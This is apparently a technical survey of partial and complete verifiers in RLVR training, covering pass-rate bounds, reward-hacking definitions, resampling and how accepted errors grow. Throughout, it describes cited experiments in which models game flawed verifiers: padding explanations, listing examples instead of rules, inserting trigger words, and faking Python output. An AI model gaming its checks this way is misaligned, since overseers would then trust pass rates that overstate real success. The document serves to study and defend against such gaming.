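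A partial verifier can fail even when nothing is trying to deceive it. Reddy and Karmakar had language models judge programs, then ran the programs to see which worked. Prompting a model to deceive the judge did not raise the model's scores, but picking from honestly generated programs produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the actual result.

A complete verifier never accepts an output that violates its specification, so an adversary would have to exploit the specification itself or the checker's implementation, or sacrifice something the specification doesn't cover.

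| Variant | Why the measure fails | Partial verifier | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly noise | Accepted outputs include errors, so the pass rate overstates success | Accepted outputs are all good, and the pass rate may understate success |
| Extremal | The relationship held only for ordinary cases | The tests may catch fewer errors under heavier search or with a new proposer | The guarantee still holds, but the checker may reject more good outputs |
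| Causal | The score rises by a route that bypasses the goal | A proposer can build outputs to pass the checks | Acceptance requires the property, unless someone alters the verdict |
| Adversarial | An agent exploits the measure for its own ends | The agent can search for accepted errors | The agent must exploit the specification, the running checker or unscored qualities |

### Pass rates and success rates

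The difference between the two kinds of verifier can also be put as an inequality, which follows from their definitions without any experiment. Let p be the pass rate, meaning the probability that the verifier accepts the proposer's output, and let s be the success rate, the probability that the output has the intended property. Let e be the probability of an accepted error and w the probability of a wrongly rejected output. To get from the accepted outputs to the good ones, we remove the accepted errors and add the wrongly rejected outputs:

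s = p − e + w

A partial verifier never rejects a good output, so w is zero and s ≤ p. A complete verifier never accepts a bad output, so e is zero and s ≥ p.

The pass rate is therefore an upper bound on the success rate with a partial verifier and a lower bound with a complete one. If every output passes, the success rate is 100% with a complete verifier but could be anything from 0 to 100% with a partial one. If no output passes, the success rate is 0% with a partial verifier, but with a complete one the proposer may have been right every time in a form the verifier didn't recognise.

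Suppose training raises the pass rate from 20% to 90%. With a partial verifier, the success rate was at most 20% before training and is at most 90% after, so it could have risen by as much as 90 points or fallen by as much as 20. With a complete verifier, the success rate was at least 20% and is now at least 90%, so it can't have fallen by more than 10 points. In general, if training with a complete verifier ends at a pass rate of p, success can't have fallen by more than 1 − p, and this limit shrinks as the proposer optimizes further. A partial verifier gives no such protection, and whether success falls depends on how accepted errors grow during training.

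### Reward hacking without accepted errors

A complete verifier does allow some harm before the pass rate reaches 100%, and this is enough to meet a well-known definition of reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, possibly with an element of chance, by which the proposer chooses what to do. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

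J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average reward a policy earns. In other words, it must be possible to do better on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but loses on the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank fixed choices of rooms in opposite orders. But the definition also covers random policies, which can be ranked in opposite orders. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages half a point on both rewards, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets nothing on the proxy and one point on the true reward.

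Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all random policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. For a verifier and a single task, setting aside the constant cases, A and G must therefore be the same set. Any mistake in either direction makes the verifier hackable, so this definition doesn't separate partial verifiers from complete ones.

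This example follows from the definition but is not in their paper. Suppose users want correct answers to mathematical questions, and a proof checker accepts only answers that come with a valid formal proof.

- Policy 1 always gives the correct answer but never a proof. Its pass rate is 0 and its success rate is 1.
- Policy 2 gives a correct answer with a proof half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Its pass rate is 0.5 and its success rate is 0.5.

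Moving from policy 1 to policy 2 raises the pass rate and halves the success rate, even though the checker never accepts an error. In the identity above, the entire loss comes from w, the wrongly rejected outputs, which falls from 1 to 0. The drop of 0.5 is the largest possible with a complete verifier at this pass rate.

Whether someone is harmed depends on what they do with rejected outputs. Someone who uses only proved answers got nothing from policy 1 and now gets correct answers to half the questions, but someone who reads every answer is worse off. With a partial verifier, the harmful outputs are among the accepted ones, so discarding rejected outputs doesn't help. Moya and colleagues apply the same definition to that case, with acceptance as the proxy and correctness as the true reward.

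Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to discover. They make an exception for simple ones, which might appear early in training and then disappear. Policy 1 could well be such a case, since a language model may answer many questions correctly before it has learned to write formal proofs. But RLVR would not immediately move the model away from policy 1, because if no answer in a group passes, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

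*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that comes closer to the distinction between the two kinds of verifier. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. It calls the proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. With a partial verifier, an optimal policy can produce only wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. With a complete verifier that accepts at least one output for every task, an optimal policy always passes and therefore always succeeds, so it can't do worse than the base policy. This guarantee fails if the verifier accepts no output for some tasks, because a policy that gets those tasks wrong is still optimal, even if the base policy got them right.

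Experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that verifiers that give too little credit do damage, but less than those that give too much. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that gave too much credit did about 2.3 times as much damage. This figure comes from only four verifiers, and a replication also found that giving too much credit did more damage but didn't settle how much more. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which random wrong rejections did more damage than random wrong acceptances.

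### Selecting from many samples

With a partial verifier, drawing more samples can lower the share of accepted outputs that are correct, even though selection leaves the proposer unchanged. In an illustrative example with two tasks, each sample on task 1 has a 10% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but accepted. Task 2 is too hard for the proposer, so its samples are never correct, but each still has a 2% chance of being accepted. For each task, the user draws samples until one passes or the limit is reached, and submits the one that passed, if any.

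With one sample per task, we expect 0.10 correct acceptances and 0.04 incorrect ones, so 71% of expected acceptances are correct. With no limit on samples, both tasks eventually yield an accepted output. The output accepted on task 1 is correct with probability 10/12, or 83%, and the one accepted on task 2 is always wrong, so the expected share of acceptances that are correct falls to 42%.

| Samples allowed per task | Expected correct acceptances | Expected accepted errors | Share correct |
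|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 66% |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 51% |
| No limit | 0.83 | 1.17 | 42% |

On task 1 alone, the share stays at 83% however many samples the user draws. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. If each sample is accepted and correct with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s (not the success rate here), then the chance of submitting a correct output after up to N samples is

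(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of acceptances that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that anything passes, which grows with N. In the two-task example, the overall share of correct acceptances falls only because task 1 usually finishes early and the remaining samples go to task 2.

If an error does as much harm as a correct output does good, the best limit in this example is 13 samples per task, even if samples take no compute. Beyond that, the next sample is more likely to add an error on task 2 than to add anything useful on task 1. If an error does four times as much harm, the user shouldn't sample at all. With a complete verifier, neither task would have accepted errors, and extra samples could only help. Even if the verifier rejected four out of five correct outputs, task 1 would still yield an accepted one after 50 samples on average.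 Sampling on task 2 would waste computing time but never produce a wrong submission.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They used the standard tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of basic programming tasks, as verifiers, and used larger test suites to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts and later attempts went to harder ones. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

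To explain this, they divided tasks into easy and hard. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had an 87% chance of writing a correct program on the easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and a 13% chance on the hard ones. The tests caught 75% of wrong programs. With these values, 84% of programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, but if the model keeps trying until every task has a passing program, the share that are correct falls to 72%.

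The paper also concludes that resampling cannot let a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted outputs are. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o by resampling. Iyengar found that the tests pass a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of weaker models' wrong programs. That is compatible with this result, which depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 22% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes so many more wrong programs.

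Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, extended the analysis to verifiers that give a score, where the user can choose how high a score to require. Let π now be the chance that a sample is correct, T the fraction of correct samples that meet the threshold and F the fraction of wrong ones that do. Sampling until something meets the threshold gives an accuracy of

Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

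If some threshold brings F to zero while T stays above zero, accuracy reaches 100%. Rejecting most correct answers slows sampling but doesn't lower accuracy. Such a threshold gives the selection advantage of a complete verifier, but only for the one proposer and question that F describes. Next year's model may produce wrong answers that reach a threshold no wrong answer from today's model reaches, whereas a complete verifier rejects wrong answers from both.

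Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy with few samples generally doesn't predict accuracy with many. Two verifiers can give the same accuracy at first, but then one levels off while the other approaches 100%, because accuracy at strict thresholds depends on a part of the score range that barely affects accuracy at lenient ones. A small trial of an imperfect verifier is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave under heavy search.

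Adding more checks helps only if they make different mistakes. In data analysed by Iyengar, eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500, and a third of these answers were each accepted by at least six models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter. Repeating Freivalds' check of matrix products reliably makes a wrong acceptance less likely because its trials are independent.

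### Problems that completeness does not solve

A checker can apply its specification perfectly and still give wrong answers if the specification is wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this by deleting one rule from an access-control policy and computing every decision from the remaining rules. The checker then gave the wrong decision in 2.3% to 10.1% of all 124,416 possible cases, depending on which rule was deleted. Comparing its decisions with the incomplete policy would not have revealed any of these errors.

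Search worsens the effects of a weak specification because it finds the easiest outputs first. If one sample in 10,000 does what the user wants and one in 100 satisfies the specification trivially, about 99% of accepted outputs will be trivial. AlphaEvolve found degenerate solutions of this sort to some geometric problems. A complete proof checker wouldn't prevent this, since the trivial outputs satisfy the specification.

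The specification may also be correct but omit qualities that the user cares about. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' verifiers checked only whether the model stated the right decision, and did so without error. It was useless for choosing between good and bad explanations, picking the worse one about half the time. Because the model almost always stated the right decision, it learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps, and the quality of its explanations stayed about the same.

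Stronger optimization can make unscored qualities much worse. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that count only some of the things a person values. If those things compete for resources, optimizing the proxy can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad, because the optimizer takes resources from whatever the proxy leaves out. For example, a proposer rewarded only for proved programs might give up speed or readability to make the proofs easier. Every accepted program would still be correct, but the proof wouldn't guarantee that it was fast or readable.

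Finally, the proposer may alter the running checker, or the checker may contain a bug like the one fixed in Lean in July 2026. Even a rarely triggered bug matters when the proposer makes many attempts. Suppose a bug lets through one in a million attempts to prove a false theorem. No correct proof exists to end the search early, so the proposer can keep trying. The chance that the checker accepts the theorem is 63% after a million independent attempts and above 99.99% after ten million.

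## How accepted errors grow during training

RLVR rewards accepted errors just as it rewards correct outputs, so each update reinforces both. The result of training depends on which grows faster.

Moya and colleagues worked this out for a verifier that never rejects a correct output. Let p be the acceptance rate (called the pass rate in the previous section) and q the share of accepted outputs that are errors. The proposer produces a correct output with probability p(1 − q) and an accepted error with probability pq. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, 35% of outputs are correct, 15% are accepted errors, and the verifier rejects the other 50%.

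The analysis assumes that training is smooth and always moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, whereas real training takes noisy steps of finite size. Under this simplification, p never falls, but q can rise or fall. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of correct outputs drops from 35% to 32%, even though the average reward rises by more than half.

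If ṗ and q̇ are the rates at which p and q change, the success rate p(1 − q) changes at the rate

(1 − q)ṗ − pq̇.

If a verifier accepts a share p of outputs, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). This changes at the rate (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇, so when p is rising, reward rises while correctness falls if pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ. This happens more easily when the acceptance rate is high. With q at 0.2, q must grow more than 1.6 times as fast as p to reduce correctness when p is 0.5, but only 0.84 times as fast when p is 0.95.

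### What makes the share of errors grow

Moya and colleagues sort outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors, which they call hacks (H), and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s̄ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that group more likely. They prove that q grows exactly when

(s̄_H − s̄_G) · (s̄_G − s̄_N) + q‖s̄_H − s̄_G‖² > 0.

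The logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q) changes at the rate (s̄_H − s̄_G) · g, where g is the direction of the update. Since the update moves probability from rejected outputs to accepted ones, g equals p(1 − p)(s̄_A − s̄_N), where s̄_A = (1 − q)s̄_G + qs̄_H is the average over accepted outputs. Substituting this gives the expression above, multiplied by p(1 − p).

The term with q in front is the *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if nothing else changes.

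The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the property that distinguishes correct outputs from rejected ones also distinguishes accepted errors from correct outputs. Suppose a model must explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. Rejected explanations cite one feature, correct ones cite three, and accepted errors are padded to eight. An update towards citing more features then raises the probability of correct explanations relative to rejected ones, and raises that of padded ones even more. If the accepted errors were very short explanations instead, the same update would make them less likely and the leakage would be negative.

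Negative leakage can create a tipping point. If the leakage is −0.3 and ‖s̄_H − s̄_G‖² is 1, the share of errors shrinks when q is below 0.3 and grows when it is above. Moya and colleagues found that the outcome similarly depended on the starting share of errors in simulations of a simple choice task. When errors made up half of the accepted outputs at the start, correctness fell throughout. When they made up 30%, it rose and then fell, and when they made up 10%, correctness and reward both improved.

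### What the training record cannot reveal

A developer who sees the reward rising can't tell from the training record whether q is rising too. Moya and colleagues prove that this is true even if the record contains every prompt, output, verdict, parameter value and gradient. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier and the same starting model, but every accepted output is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm based on these records therefore goes off equally often in both worlds, even though only the second has errors.

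Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help much, because the record doesn't show which ones. Any way of guessing whether a given accepted output is correct will be wrong at least half the time in some case that fits the record. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs, because the record would also fit a case in which the correct outputs and the errors were swapped.

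These results assume that the developer knows nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts. A developer who notices that explanations now cite nearly every feature may well suspect padding, but only because they know what a good explanation looks like. A proof that the verifier is complete is also outside information, because it rules out any possibility that an accepted output is wrong.

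In an audit, a person or a better checker determines whether a particular accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to correct each update. Lowering the probability of these errors can also lower the probability of correct outputs, since the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct outputs. Their guarantee holds only if the audits cover every error the model makes and the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors.

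Another experiment used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted output raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Partial auditing therefore worked better than the theorem guarantees, but the task had one obvious shortcut, which a few audits were enough to reveal. Errors that each take a different form would probably need more audits.

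The analysis also depends on the verifier never rejecting a correct output. If it rejects some, correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer, as in the earlier example of a model that stopped producing correct answers that lacked proofs.

### Training against seven flawed verifiers

Few tasks allow every output to be audited, but the access-control task from the previous section does, because the program that Arunkumar and colleagues used for exact scoring can check all 124,416 possible requests. The true score of an explanation combines precision, the fraction of cited features that matter, with recall, the fraction of a smallest sufficient set of features that the explanation cites. Suppose exactly three features matter. An explanation that cites only those features scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has full recall but a precision of 3/8, so it scores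 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features determine the decision gives both explanations full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters against seven kinds of flawed verifier. They also scored every output exactly, but did not use those scores in training. The model started at 0.731 and reached 0.871 when trained on exact scores instead. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from separate runs.

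| Flaw in the verifier | True score after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | No signal in 137 of 150 steps |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padding |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 0.692 | Padding |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 | Smaller improvement |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | Decline |
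| Misreads each feature at random 30% of the time | 0.641 | Decline |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | No measurable harm |
| Relies on a language model to read the citations | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

The verifier's score was a poor measure of how well the model did. Under the sufficiency check, it rose while the true score fell, and under the recall check, it ended at 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. With the missing rule, the verifier's score was far too low, but the model did about as well as with exact scoring. RLVR compares answers to the same question, so a verifier that gives every answer too little credit but ranks them correctly still trains the model toward better answers.

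Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The error was 0.504 for the decision-only check and 0.208 for the sufficiency check. In the original experiment, the loss compared with exact scoring was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the fraction of training steps that gave any signal.

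Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training settings. They found the same patterns, and the sufficiency check did some damage in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage was smaller, with losses between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. One repeat also suggests that the same flaw does more damage when the model is more capable. When the second model started at 0.764 instead of 0.672, its loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087.

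The padding was also hard to see on real public access policies that the models had not trained on. The padding model had the highest overall score there, 0.779, because citing nearly everything gave it very high recall, but its precision tied for the lowest of any model.

### Listing examples instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut in models companies had already released. The task gives a model descriptions of some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and the direction each train goes, east or west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions, for instance "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the given trains and accepts it if every resulting direction is correct.

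A model can pass by submitting a list stating that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. GPT-5 sometimes made such a list look like a rule by stating that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name. The verifier is partial because it accepts every correct list as well as every correct rule.

To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues gave the trains and cars new names and checked the same submission again. The red-car rule still works because the colours haven't changed, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. Renaming closes this loophole but doesn't make the verifier complete. A submission could still describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths, and it would pass after the renaming without stating the rule.

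GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it on 368. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort, but took it on 32 tasks at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Models that Helff and colleagues believed had not gone through RLVR never took it. This is weak evidence that RLVR is the cause, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo 3 32B, an open model trained with RLVR, also never took the shortcut, though its successor, which received more RLVR, took it 13 times.

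Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original verifier and the other with the renaming check. For the copy trained with the original verifier, the scores from the original verifier and the renaming check rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and after 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The copy trained with the renaming check never developed a gap.

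### How much noise training can tolerate

Other researchers have found that training copes well with a large number of wrong verdicts. This is what we would expect if the errors are random. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, whatever the answers look like. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being correct is

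J = 1 − a − b.

If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, and correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis in which a lower J slows learning proportionally but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive and no penalty holds the model near its starting point.

For a partial verifier, b is zero, so J is positive unless the verifier accepts everything. If the errors were random, a model would eventually learn the task even from a very lenient partial verifier. A model doesn't learn the task from the sufficiency check because the check's errors are systematic, meaning they depend on something the model can learn to put in its answers.

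In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors on basic programming problems. They reversed every test result for every answer to a randomly chosen fraction f of the questions. This reverses the updates for those questions, so the average update is 1 − 2f times the normal one, or 60% of it at f = 20%, before any limits on the size of updates. The average score stayed within one percentage point of error-free training at the tested rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

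Plesner and colleagues found that the same rate of error did more harm when it affected individual answers than when it affected whole questions. The best score was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when they reversed the verdicts on every answer to 10% of questions, and 0.864 when they reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual answers. They note that these random reversals do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether each program would pass. With a small judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the reward it gave kept rising. With a larger judge, the score reached 0.871.

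Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, were less optimistic even about random errors. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems and found that generating 32 answers per question instead of 8 did not fully make up for the performance lost to wrong verdicts. In another test, however, a model trained with 30% errors in both directions and 64 answers per question beat one trained with no errors and 4 answers per question. More computation can therefore make up for some errors, although it would also have improved the error-free run.

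The experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances, comes from the same paper. The evidence for this difference is weak, because each setting had a single run and the formulas fitted to the final accuracies don't agree. For the smaller model, the formula implies that a 50% rate of false acceptances alone lowers accuracy by 14 points, while a 50% rate of false rejections alone lowers it by 10. For the larger model, it implies that either kind of error alone gives higher accuracy than a perfect verifier, which is more likely to be an artifact of the curve fitting than a real benefit.

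The direction of the error matters much more when errors are systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted specific flaws in an otherwise perfect verifier. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and then do the sum more or less properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write imitation Python code and make up the result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

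Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the trigger are better or worse than average at the start of training. If they are common and worse than average, rewarding them teaches the model to do the task badly. If they are rare and worse than average, the trigger tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it. If they are better than average, the model still learns something useful, but it stops improving once every answer contains the trigger and earns the same reward.

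A lower overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee better training. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When they removed half of this range, so that only overestimates or only underestimates passed, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but training went worse. They suggest that errors on one side steadily push the model away from the right answer.

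Systematic false rejections were much less harmful. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. A complete verifier can make only false rejections, so this evidence suggests that its mistakes mostly delay training. But if it rejects every answer to some type of question, the model can't learn from those questions.

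Occasional access to a perfect verifier also helps. Using one every tenth step overcame most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger. The flawed verifier gave every answer that used the trigger the same reward, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

### Errors that spread from one question to another

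Some systematic errors don't spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for a set of programming problems with training on stricter tests, and accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.20 points. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the wrong programs those tests accepted did not become more common over 800 steps.

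One explanation is that training only amplifies errors the original model already made. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives an accepted error 5% of the time and otherwise gives rejected answers. If training makes accepted answers nine times as likely relative to rejected ones, the model will give correct answers 60% of the time, accepted errors 15% and rejected answers 25%. Errors make up a fifth of the accepted answers both before and after training.

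Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, errors fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the errors' share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

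The number of problems that accept the same error matters because the network uses one set of parameters to answer every problem. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give that answer elsewhere, and training on a problem that rejects it makes the network less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same error no longer mattered.

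One hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree is that accepted errors grow more readily when they work on many problems. The other experiments in this section fit this hypothesis. Padding an explanation or listing the trains works on nearly every question, so each success reinforces the habit. Exploiting a gap in the tests for one programming problem usually doesn't help with the next. At high learning rates, however, even errors that were accepted on only one problem became more common.

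### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for accepted errors before a model can learn them. One way is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to expose its bugs. Ray's comparison of flawed and stricter verifiers, described earlier, works this way. It alters outputs for tasks with known answers, for example by adding a contradictory answer or changing a value, and collects the cases that only the flawed verifier accepts.

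In one test, a verifier checked requests to software tools, such as one for scheduling a meeting. A version that checked only whether the required fields were present accepted 87% of the wrong requests. Checking the name of the tool reduced this to 75%, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 37%. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text removed the rest. Without seeing the verifier's code, a search through a fixed set of output templates found an accepted error within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials.

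Ray also ran existing open-source checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and those 10 all mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, while Math-Verify could read 90. A third checker, for tool requests, accepted none of 80 wrong requests because it couldn't read any of them. An error rate of zero is therefore informative only when reported with the share of good outputs the checker accepts.

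Fuzzing is a partial check of the verifier. It can prove that the verifier is incomplete by finding an error that the verifier accepts, but it can't rule out accepted errors among alterations that nobody tried. Its results also depend on the stricter version, which may miss some errors too.

It also matters which errors a developer fixes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives to many different questions. Finding these answers requires sampling from the model as well as testing the verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an audit of this kind, done before training, that predicted where the tests would later reward wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit used 16 samples per problem and that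 repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

Auditing a verifier on the starting model's outputs can miss errors that only a better model would make. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and end of training.

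## How much a passed test suite shows

The usual verifier for AI-written code is a suite of unit tests. A suite for a function that recognises leap years might check that 2024 gives "yes", 2023 gives "no" and 1900 gives "no". The function passes only if all three tests pass.

Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A function that checks only divisibility by 4 fails on 1900. A function that checks divisibility by 4 and 100 but not by 400 passes all three tests, yet wrongly answers "no" for 2000.

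SWE-bench, a widely used collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects, grades code changes in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests. The first fails on the original code and should pass after the change. The second already passes and must keep passing, which guards against breaking something else. OpenAI takes a pass on the first group to mean that the change solves the issue. But even with the right expected results, the tests are only a partial verifier, so passing them doesn't prove that the issue is solved.

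### When passing would prove correctness

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out when testing could show the absence of bugs, and called a test *ideal* if passing it implies that the program is correct on every input. A suite that is ideal for every program a proposer might submit is a complete verifier.

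Goodenough and Gerhart looked for rules for choosing test inputs that would guarantee that a passing program has no bugs. They showed that a rule does this if it is both *reliable* and *valid*. A rule is reliable if every set of inputs it permits gives the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, whenever the program has a bug, at least one permitted set exposes it. A program with a bug therefore fails every permitted set, because validity means that at least one set exposes the bug and reliability means that the others give the same verdict.

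For leap years, the rule could be to pick one year from each of four groups: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and years divisible by 400. If the function's answer depends only on the year's group, the rule is reliable and valid, and passing the tests for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 proves the function correct. If a mistaken special case makes the function wrong only for 2096, the rule is no longer reliable, because test sets that include 2096 fail and the others pass.

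The proof therefore requires outside knowledge about the program, as in the earlier example of formulas already known to be quadratic. People who test a language model's code usually don't have this knowledge. And if the proposer can write any program, no suite that leaves out an input is ideal, because a program can store the expected answers for the tested inputs and be wrong on all the others.

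### The chance of passing random tests

Without an ideal test, we can still ask how likely a bad program is to pass. Suppose it gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester picks k inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − ε, so the program passes all of them with probability

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

The function that gets every 400th year wrong has a 78% chance of passing 100 random tests. With ε = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, the formula gives the 90% mentioned earlier, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. A program with an error rate above 3/k has less than a 5% chance of passing k tests, so passing 1,000 tests is decent evidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. With an error rate just under 0.3%, a function that runs a million times a day could still make almost 3,000 mistakes daily.

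The formula can underestimate how much handwritten tests show. A programmer tests 1900 because mistakes are likely there, and one such test can show as much as hundreds of random ones.

However, the formula is too optimistic once a proposer optimizes against the suite, because it assumes that the program is independent of the tests. Selecting programs by their test results weakens this assumption a little. If a proposer submits a million programs, each wrong on a different random 1% of inputs, about 43 of them will pass 1,000 tests. Relatively few more tests can make up for this. To keep the expected number of accepted programs with a 0.1% error rate below 0.05, a tester needs about 3,000 tests for one candidate and about 17,000 for a million.

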